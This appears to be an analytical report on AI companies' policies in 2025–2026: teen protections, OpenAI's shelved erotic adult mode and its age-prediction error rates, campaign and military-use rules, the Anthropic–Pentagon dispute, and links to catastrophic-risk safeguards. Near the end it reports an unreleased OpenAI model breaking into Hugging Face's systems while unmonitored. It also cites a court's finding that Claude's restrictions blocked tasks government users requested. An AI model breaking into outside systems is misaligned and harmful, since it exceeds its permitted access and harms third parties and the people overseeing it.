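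OpenAI's test and the institute's probably measured different failures, which would explain why the self-harm score of 98.7% seems to conflict with the institute's finding that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of crisis referrals. A model can avoid every forbidden statement about self-harm and still not tell a teenager to call someone. OpenAI's test would pass that answer if no rule required a referral, but the institute's would not. The institute's measure seems more relevant to someone in danger.

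In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects, with the largest gains on eating disorders and restricted goods. OpenAI had built the teen rules into Astra's main safety training and tested the model with the under-18 protections switched on. These results don't apply to the other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, which OpenAI evaluates separately for users under 18 in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

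Better scores also don't protect a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult. When ChatGPT for Teens launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute noted that nobody outside the company knew how well it could detect users who were logged out or had given a false age. OpenAI still has not published how often its age prediction misses a minor. Its latest restriction for teenagers, the narrower answers about weapons announced on 30 October 2026, depends on the same prediction.

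## OpenAI's plan for adult content and why it was shelved

OpenAI built age prediction partly so that it could relax its rules for adults. In October 2025 Sam Altman promised that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT by December. OpenAI postponed this adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 without releasing it. OpenAI withdrew even though xAI already offered a sexualised chatbot companion and users were asking OpenAI for something similar, which makes the episode a useful test of the claim that competition lowers standards.

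### From a ban to a promise

OpenAI had dealt with erotica before. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of a New York Times essay, Steven Adler describes a crisis in the spring of 2021, when he led the company's product safety team. Players of a text adventure game built on OpenAI's technology were having sexual conversations with the AI, which sometimes started them. Some of these conversations involved children or violent abductions. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses. According to Adler, the company worried less about erotica itself than about some users' intense attachment to chatbots, which it had no safe way to manage.

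OpenAI reopened the question of whether to allow adult content in May 2024. Joanne Jang, who helped write the first Model Spec, said the company wanted to discuss whether it should always ban erotic text and nude images (Michigan Public, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI exploring how to 'responsibly' make AI erotica*, 2024). In December, Altman agreed with a user that ChatGPT needed a "grown up mode" (Windows Central). He also included it in his list of the most common requests for 2025 (TechRadar, *Sam Altman reveals your biggest requests for OpenAI in 2025*). The February 2025 Model Spec then allowed erotica in suitable contexts.

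In an August 2025 podcast, Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, and that such features could "juice growth or revenue" but would conflict with the company's long-term goals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, contrasted those remarks with the announcement of 14 October. Altman didn't quite contradict himself, since a text mode isn't an avatar, but his October post also promised a ChatGPT that would act like a friend if the user wanted one.

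The post surprised OpenAI's staff. It came hours after the company introduced a council of outside experts on well-being and AI. In December, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved the expected launch to the first quarter of 2026, according to a news report on LexisNexis. In early March, OpenAI delayed it again, without setting a new date, to work on "higher priority" improvements. A spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults but that "getting the experience right will take more time", as quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*.

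The Financial Times reported on 25 March that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product (The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). In September there was still no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests (Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). OpenAI had not revived the plan by early December 2026, though it hasn't ruled out doing so.

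### Erotic text without pictures

Adult mode would have let users have lewd text conversations but not generate explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. An OpenAI spokesperson described the planned output as smut rather than pornography.

That design would have avoided the worst of what happened with Grok, since a chatbot that produces only text can't edit photographs to make people appear undressed. In 2024, Tiffany Li, a law professor at the University of San Francisco, thought abusive text was less direct and invasive than abusive images, but warned that people might use such text in romance scams.

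Even text proved hard to control. OpenAI had spent years training its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers struggled to make them produce it reliably. Models trained on datasets that included sexual material also generated scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Under a complete ban, a filter only has to detect sexual text. For adult mode, it would also have had to determine whether the characters were adults and had consented, which a story may leave unclear for many pages.

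### How many minors age prediction would miss

OpenAI began using age prediction on ordinary ChatGPT accounts in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the system applies the stricter settings when it is unsure of a user's age, and that adults given those settings by mistake can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Persona asks for a live selfie or, in some countries, an identity document.

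The system had trouble recognising minors. At one point it classed about 12% of them as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. About 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so the number treated as adults would have been

100 million × 0.12 = 12 million

ChatGPT's total audience grew from 800 million weekly users in January 2026 to more than a billion in September. If the number of minors grew in proportion, the same error rate would now let through about 15 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

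Other reports gave an error rate of about 10% of all users, which is much less informative because the figure that matters for erotica is the share of minors the system misclassifies as adults. With 100 million minors among 800 million users, a system that classed everyone as an adult would be wrong only 12.5% of the time, even though it missed every minor.

The 12 million is an estimate of how many minors could have passed the age check, and not all of them would have looked for erotica. The number who could have gained access also depends on what OpenAI meant by "verified" adults. The Next Web reported that the plan relied on age prediction rather than strict identity checks. If OpenAI had also asked everyone who turned on adult mode for a document, and a hypothetical 5% of the misclassified minors had got past that check, for example with a parent's passport, at most 600,000 would have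 gained access. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* still said that accounts already classed as adult would not see the option to verify their age, so a child mistaken for an adult would not normally encounter a second check.

OpenAI could also miss fewer minors by treating more of the accounts it is unsure about as minors' accounts. Suppose a stricter setting missed only 2% of minors but misclassified 10% of adults. Two million minors would get through, while 70 million of the roughly 700 million adults would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's restrictions. Altman (2025) accepted in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that asking for identification compromises adults' privacy, but considered it worthwhile. Although Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, some adults would still hesitate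 to show a passport to read erotica.

### The case for adult mode

Altman defended the plan mainly as a matter of adults' freedom. In September 2025 he wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't flirt much by default, but that an adult who asks for flirtation should get it. After the October announcement he compared the new rules to the ratings that keep children out of some films, and said that OpenAI wasn't the world's moral police. On this view, a company that can keep children out has no good reason to stop adults from reading what they could lawfully buy in a bookshop.

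Jang's argument was about creative work. Under the 2024 Model Spec, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to write a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train, although novelists often write such scenes. She thought the model should perhaps write that story, and that the same principle might extend to lawful, non-abusive images and video. A writer who needs one explicit chapter isn't looking for a companion, so most worries about emotional dependence don't apply.

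Renee DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, saw serious risks but thought it better for OpenAI to offer legal pornography "with safety in mind" than for people to get it from open models with no such protection. Her point has become stronger since 2024. Nolan cites a study by the investment firm Ark Invest in which adult-focused AI platforms took 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans had dominated, up from 1.5% a year earlier. If OpenAI refuses to serve those customers, they can still find erotica elsewhere, and they may turn to companies that take fewer precautions.

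### The warnings

When OpenAI briefed its council on well-being in January 2026, all eight members opposed the plan. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Employees also warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and users neglecting real relationships.

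The freedom argument doesn't fully resolve the concern about dependence. An adult can choose to read an erotic story, but someone who has come to rely on a chatbot that acts like a lover may find it hard to stop. But people already form such attachments without an adult mode. In a Vantage Point Counseling Services survey of 1,012 American adults, nearly one in three said they had had at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. Keeping explicit text out of ChatGPT would not prevent those relationships, although adding it might deepen them.

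Nobody had good evidence of how much harm the mode would do. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had mitigated serious mental health problems among its users, but Adler complained that Altman offered little proof. Later that month, OpenAI published figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis, but gave no earlier ones for comparison. It also published better test scores for its model, but those couldn't show whether fewer people were being harmed. Adler proposed regular public reports, perhaps quarterly, so that outsiders could follow the trend.

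At least two people who objected to the plan left the company. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that a senior employee resigned over it and told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family". TechRadar reported that OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, soon after she raised concerns about the mode. The company said her departure was unrelated to her objections and cited an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false".

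The investor Mark Cuban also thought the plan was bad business. He predicted that parents wouldn't trust OpenAI's age checks and would "push their kids to every other LLM" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If he was right, ChatGPT could lose users even if adult mode attracted new ones.

### Why OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI said it shelved the plan for lack of "empirical evidence" about erotic chats and attachment. That is a sensible reason to wait, but the evidence was just as limited when Altman announced the plan. The council's warning doesn't fully explain the decision either, because OpenAI told the members in January that it would go ahead despite their objections. Safety problems that emerged during the work may have mattered more. The company had assumed it could keep minors out and keep the content legal, and its engineers were struggling with both.

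Some investors also objected, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. As a rough comparison, if adult mode had earned as much as all Grok and X subscriptions did in 2025, about $365 million, it would have added less than 2% to OpenAI's annualised revenue, which passed $20 billion that year. Grok's images had also shown in January how quickly sexual content could become an international scandal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering a stock market listing as early as 2026, which would have made investors' opinions harder to ignore.

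The legal risk had grown too. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and in the week it shelved adult mode it told investors they were among the main risks to its business. If someone had died after an erotic relationship with ChatGPT, the family's lawyers could have told a jury that OpenAI's own advisers had unanimously warned against the product. Regulators were also paying attention to age checks. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argued that under new laws in Britain and California, asking users to tick a box to confirm their age would no longer be enough.

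Finally, OpenAI wanted its staff to work on other things. It announced the end of the Sora video app in the same week, and executives called both projects "side quests". Investors preferred a "super app" that would combine ChatGPT with coding tools for businesses. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) cites TechCrunch on OpenAI's growing competition with Anthropic and others for business customers and defence contracts. The change of priorities explains the timing well but is less convincing as the whole explanation, because a text mode needs far less computing power than a video app, and OpenAI could have postponed the text mode again without committing itself to long-term research.

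OpenAI most likely shelved the plan because the legal and reputational risks had come to outweigh a modest gain, and because the change of priorities made it easy to drop. Safety concerns contributed, but perhaps mainly by increasing those risks. This judgement is tentative because most of what is known about the internal debate comes from unnamed sources in two newspapers.

### What the withdrawal means for the race argument

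When OpenAI announced the plan, critics, including the Center for Humane Technology in *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough*, saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom in which competitive pressure was making companies sacrifice safety. Commercial motives probably played a part, since the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue. But if each company had to match its least cautious rival, OpenAI would not have given up the product five months after announcing it, while Grok kept its permissive modes.

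The example of Alder and Birch helps explain the withdrawal. In it, loosening benefits a company only if the users it gains outweigh the lawsuits, bad press and lost business. For OpenAI the expected gain was small, and the downside grew over the winter. xAI could respond to the same demand in the opposite way because it was smaller and had built its brand on permissiveness, so it had more to gain from sexual content and less of a reputation to protect.

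A sexual chatbot might have won OpenAI customers from Replika or Grok, but it could have put off the businesses that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to sign up. OpenAI gave priority to business customers in March 2026, so commercial pressure seems to have worked against erotica in this case.

A theory that can explain both the announcement and the withdrawal needs care, because almost any decision can look profitable afterwards. Testing it properly would require estimating the gains and costs before a company acts. Restraint was also easy in this case because OpenAI had never released adult mode, so no customers lost a feature they were used to. When it replaced GPT-4o, by contrast, thousands of users protested and the company brought the model back. If adult mode had launched in December 2025 as planned, OpenAI might have found it much harder to withdraw three months later.

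OpenAI's decision did not make its rivals stricter. Smaller and less closely watched companies still sell sexual chatbots, so the users DiResta had in mind are no safer. OpenAI kept its looser written rules on erotica, and it now uses age prediction to decide which accounts to move to ChatGPT for Teens. If the system became better at recognising minors, OpenAI could revive adult mode without changing its usage policy.

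## Government pressure on rules for political speech and military use

In setting rules on political speech and military use, AI companies had to consider the US government, which accused them of censorship while offering them large contracts. Some rules may have changed because officials wanted them to, rather than because the old rules were mistaken or a rival had loosened first. The evidence for this is thin on political speech but much stronger on military use, where the Pentagon demanded a particular contract term in 2026 and excluded Anthropic for refusing it.

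### Complaints of censorship and the order on "woke AI"

In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not Elon Musk's xAI. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration to find out whether officials had pushed them to make AI systems censor lawful speech. Jordan thought government pressure had made the companies' rules too strict. His letters gave the companies a reason to show that their models would discuss conservative views.

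President Donald Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan and not to slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these rules, the vendor may have to pay for its removal.

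The order covers only what the government buys, and guidance issued that December lets vendors show they comply largely through documents such as usage policies and descriptions of their models. But companies usually train one model for all their customers, so a requirement for agencies could affect the answers everyone gets. The order's idea of neutrality is also open to dispute. The only example of dogma it names is one conservatives oppose, so a company could satisfy the officials enforcing it with a model that is still biased.

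OpenAI revised its Model Spec in favour of open discussion three weeks after Trump took office. This was a month before Jordan's letters and five months before the order, so neither can have caused the revision. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was not trying to appease the new administration and that the changes reflected a long-held belief in giving users more control. Outsiders cannot check that denial against the company's internal records. But OpenAI's models stayed near the bottom of SpeechMap's ranking for willingness to write contentious text, which would be odd if the company had changed its rules mainly to satisfy people who complained of censorship.

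Anthropic also presents its work on political balance as a service to users. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes rewarding Claude in training for treating different viewpoints with equal depth. On Anthropic's own test, a model loses points if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Good scores on such a test may not protect a company from accusations of bias. Two months before Anthropic published these scores, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company", according to the Maryland radio station WFMD. He was objecting to its limits on military use, not to Claude's political answers.

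### Campaign content

Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same critics in Washington but now have very different rules on election campaigns. Under Anthropic's June 2024 policy, users could not "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". The policy also banned lobbying, so a charity couldn't use Claude to ask a legislator to support a bill. In September 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ban to uses that are "deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or involve voter and campaign targeting". It explained that users had found the old rule hindered policy research, civic education and political writing.

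The November 2026 version no longer mentions voter targeting. Anthropic now prohibits, among other things, automated messages to voters or officials "at scale that conceal their artificial origin", false information about candidates, and attempts to suppress turnout through deception or intimidation. The company already regarded honest campaigning as an ordinary use in April 2026, when it tested its models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones and counted "creating campaign content" as legitimate.

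OpenAI still prohibits "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the meaning of campaigning to producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT for internal memos, data analysis and speeches that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT for campaign emails, texts or public chatbots, or for tailored messages, even if a person reviews them first. OpenAI wants the restrictions to give the public and governments "more time to adapt to AI".

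Applied to some typical tasks, the rules compare as follows:

| Task | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a speech for a candidate | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write an honest email to 5,000 supporters | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Draft an honest lobbying letter | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
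| Tailor messages to individual voters | Banned | Banned | No longer named | Banned |
| Invent an endorsement | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |

OpenAI's rule is clear about mass emails but less clear about small requests. It includes posts among its prohibited examples but defines campaigning as messaging at scale, so a voter who wants one post praising a candidate can't easily tell whether the rule applies.

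Government pressure explains this difference poorly, since it would have pushed both companies in the same direction. The executive order also concerns slanted answers and doesn't require companies to serve campaigns. Competition doesn't explain it well either, because OpenAI kept its ban through the 2026 midterm elections even though a campaign that wants help with mass emails can already switch to Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 change seems to have corrected an overly broad rule. Its reasons for no longer naming voter targeting in 2026 are less clear. The complaints that justified the 2025 change don't apply here, since a ban on targeting didn't stop anyone from writing about politics.

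### Opening models to military customers

Three large AI companies relaxed their limits on military work in just over a year. OpenAI went first, in January 2024, when it removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses but kept its ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. Within a week Anna Makanju, then a vice-president at the company, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity software, and that people had taken the old wording as a ban on such projects. That December OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones.

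Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but the licence terms ruled out military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for American defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes despite the ban. American agencies that respected the terms had gone without Llama. Meta argued that the United States and its allies should benefit from its models, and that American open models should become the world standard ahead of China's.

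In 2018 Google promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It made the promise after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 4 February 2025 Google deleted both commitments. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

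In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon now had four competing suppliers and could turn to another if one refused its terms.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

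On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had nearly finished removing Claude from classified work.

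The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides mostly disagreed about who should decide how the military uses AI. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said operational control belonged to the military and "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

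The best argument for the Pentagon is that a commander who depends on a system needs to know it won't stop during an operation because the supplier interprets a contract differently. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system "reserves control over lawful military uses". This concern had some basis in experience. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad.

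Anthropic, however, says it never objected to particular operations or tried to limit Claude's use case by case, and it accepts that the military makes military decisions. It also says its contracts had never covered the two uses it refused, autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, which would mean the Pentagon was asking for something new. It considers today's AI too unreliable for such weapons and believes such surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its concern about weapons is partly technical and could fade as models improve, but better models would make surveillance easier.

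### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the challenges went to different courts. The courts reached nearly opposite conclusions about his motives.

| Government measure | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's systems under a 2018 supply chain law | Federal appeals court in Washington upheld it, 25 September 2026 | Still in force |
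| Similar designation under a second law | Federal court in San Francisco struck it down, 27 August 2026 | Blocked |
| Ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government | Same San Francisco ruling | Blocked |
| Order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Same San Francisco ruling | Blocked |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She emphasised that the ban on contractors covered even business unrelated to the military. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she found the government's actions to be "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's views.

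The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

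The two courts disagreed about retaliation, but both would let the Pentagon choose another supplier. Lin wrote in her preliminary ruling in March (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*) that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could look for a supplier that allowed "all lawful uses". The measures she blocked went far beyond the Pentagon's own systems, which made them easier to see as punishment.

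On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Vincent reported on 21 October that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

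### What OpenAI accepted

Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also claimed to have three red lines. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* lists them as mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes decisions that require human approval.

These limits resemble Anthropic's but depend much more on existing law and policy. The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*. If the Pentagon changed its policy to let drones choose targets without human control in some areas, the clause might no longer prohibit this. Anthropic's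 ban would have stayed in force until the company agreed to lift it. Relying on the law also leaves gaps in the limits on surveillance, since American agencies can buy some personal data from brokers without a warrant.

OpenAI argues that its technical controls make up for this. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it says it runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own security-cleared staff involved and has "full discretion" over its safety systems. It contrasts this with labs that removed safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. But if OpenAI has full discretion, its models could also refuse a lawful military task, a possibility that was part of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The Pentagon may have been satisfied because OpenAI conceded the principle in its contract, so OpenAI would have to treat a refusal as a fault to fix and could not defend it as a right.

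In July 2026, OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*. The accompanying principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, decisions on the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", and attempts to evade the law or oversight. But targeting is "not categorically disallowed", and neither are offensive operations. The principles don't require a person to approve every action by a weapon, provided that people make informed decisions about the types of target, the area, the duration and the other conditions of its use.

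OpenAI's usage policy of 20 November 2026 incorporates these principles and prohibits national security, law enforcement or intelligence uses "without our review and approval". A copy of the policy printed in October 2025 already required approval for national security and intelligence uses, but not specifically for law enforcement.

In its review, OpenAI considers the customer, the proposed use, the safeguards and the customer's commitments to comply. Approval covers only that customer and use, under the agreed conditions. The review can prevent harmful projects, but OpenAI can also use it to grant selected partners exceptions to its usage policy, which bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" for ordinary customers. OpenAI compares its decisions to case law, with each one guiding the next. But it promises to share those precedents only within the company, so outsiders will struggle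 to tell how strictly it applies the principles.

Anthropic's policy also allows government contracts with different restrictions if the company judges the safeguards adequate. Readers of either company's public rules therefore can't tell what a particular military customer is allowed to do. Both companies could loosen their terms for governments without changing those public rules.

### Separating state pressure from competition

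When the government is also the customer, its demands are hard to distinguish from ordinary market pressure. Any buyer can ask for looser terms, and a supplier may accept them to beat a rival. State pressure is different because a company that refuses can lose more than the sale. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies a similar distinction in Lin's ruling, between rejecting a supplier's terms and using other government powers to punish the supplier.

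Suppose a contract is worth $200 million to a company, but giving up its usage limits to win it would cost $500 million in lost staff, customers and reputation (both figures are hypothetical). The company would turn the contract down. If the government also threatened penalties that would cost the company $1 billion, refusing would cost $1.2 billion, including the lost contract, and the company would have reason to give in. A rule change that comes only after such a threat therefore suggests state pressure rather than competition for contracts.

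By this test, the search for government business best explains OpenAI's change in January 2024. Google still had its weapons pledge and Meta still had its military ban, so OpenAI wasn't matching either rival, and no official is known to have threatened it. Competition explains Google's change better, because Google acted after two rivals had opened their models to military customers and cited global competition as a reason. Meta's change is harder to explain. Meta gives Llama away, so it had less to gain from a contract than its rivals did, and criticism over the Chinese military's use of Llama may have mattered more.

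State pressure best explains why "all lawful purposes" became the standard term in 2026, since Hegseth ordered it for the Pentagon's AI contracts. But competition made his demand effective. If all four suppliers had insisted on Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or do without the leading American models. OpenAI's acceptance made it easier to exclude Anthropic, which showed other suppliers that they could be excluded too if they refused.

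That cost is uncertain. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but Amodei had said publicly that the "vast majority" of its customers would be unaffected. In April the appeals court cited evidence that the company had gained from its refusal, according to a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude was second in the App Store. The simple race argument leaves out that keeping a strict rule can evidently attract customers too.

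Lin's ruling removed the broadest penalties for refusing the Pentagon's terms. If the full appeals court also overturned the exclusion, a company that refused would risk losing little more than the contract.

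## Whether looser content rules weaken safeguards against catastrophic risk

There is only limited evidence that companies that relax their rules on erotica, satire or politics also grow careless about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed some content rules while tightening their limits on biology and hacking. Anthropic also made probably the biggest retreat from a catastrophic-risk commitment, though its content rules are among the strictest. The link is more plausible at xAI. Persuasion is a special case because OpenAI moved that risk from its safety framework to its content rules.

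### Separate rules, tests and staff

Companies manage catastrophic risk through frontier safety frameworks, which are written commitments to test models for dangerous capabilities and apply set safeguards when a model has them. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. The Critical threshold applies to models that could open unprecedented routes, and it requires safeguards during development as well.

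According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These conditions do not include taste or offence. An erotic story or a limerick about a king fails most of them, so a model would not cross a threshold by writing more such material.

In October 2024, Anthropic described the protections it planned under its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They combine customer vetting, real-time classifiers, slower checks for signs of misuse, and quick fixes when someone gets around the other protections. The company introduced these protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN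 and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025). Letting Claude write campaign speeches does not change how a classifier detects dangerous biology.

Some harms are also easier to stop than others after a policy mistake. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. The videos had already hurt his family, but the company could stop making more, whereas it couldn't recall a virus after its release. A company can therefore reasonably experiment with its rules on satire while refusing to experiment with those on pathogens.

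Assigning content rules and catastrophic risk to different staff would help keep decisions about them separate. OpenAI had a Preparedness team to assess catastrophic risks, but the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded it at the end of July and given responsibility for biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that its research leaders for each kind of risk all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, specialists handle each risk, and neither account suggests that they also set content rules, such as whether ChatGPT may flirt. But the same top executives oversee both kinds of decision.

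### How one could still affect the other

Chat models learn to refuse requests for sexual stories and for instructions for making weapons through the same kind of training, so a company that trains a model to refuse less may weaken both kinds of refusal. Something like this happened to GPT-3.5, whose later versions became less safe as they refused less.

Separate classifiers limit the damage but don't remove it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 10% of dangerous biology requests and a classifier misses 5% of those answers. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the share of dangerous requests that succeed is

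0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

If retraining for looser content raised the model's share to 20%, the total would rise to 1%, which is still low because of the classifier but is double an attacker's previous chance of success. Retraining doesn't have to have this effect. With safe completion, OpenAI's models became more helpful while their unsafe answers about biology became less dangerous.

Content rules and safeguards against catastrophic risk are also connected through the companies' leaders. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. The same leadership told its well-being council that it would go ahead with erotica, although all eight members objected. It could also overrule the safety group, especially when a delay would help a rival.

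Critics also worry that companies will handle catastrophic risks the way they handled image and video tools, which they repeatedly released and then restricted after complaints. That method is tolerable when someone notices the harm quickly and the company can stop it, but it would be disastrous for a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen. No public evidence shows that companies have started handling catastrophic risks this way. OpenAI's most serious known failure in 2026, in which an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, had a different cause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI was testing the model internally without protections that its public products had at the time,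 and it later said those protections would probably have prevented the break-in. Nothing suggests that the rules on what ChatGPT may write contributed.

### What narrow training does to a model

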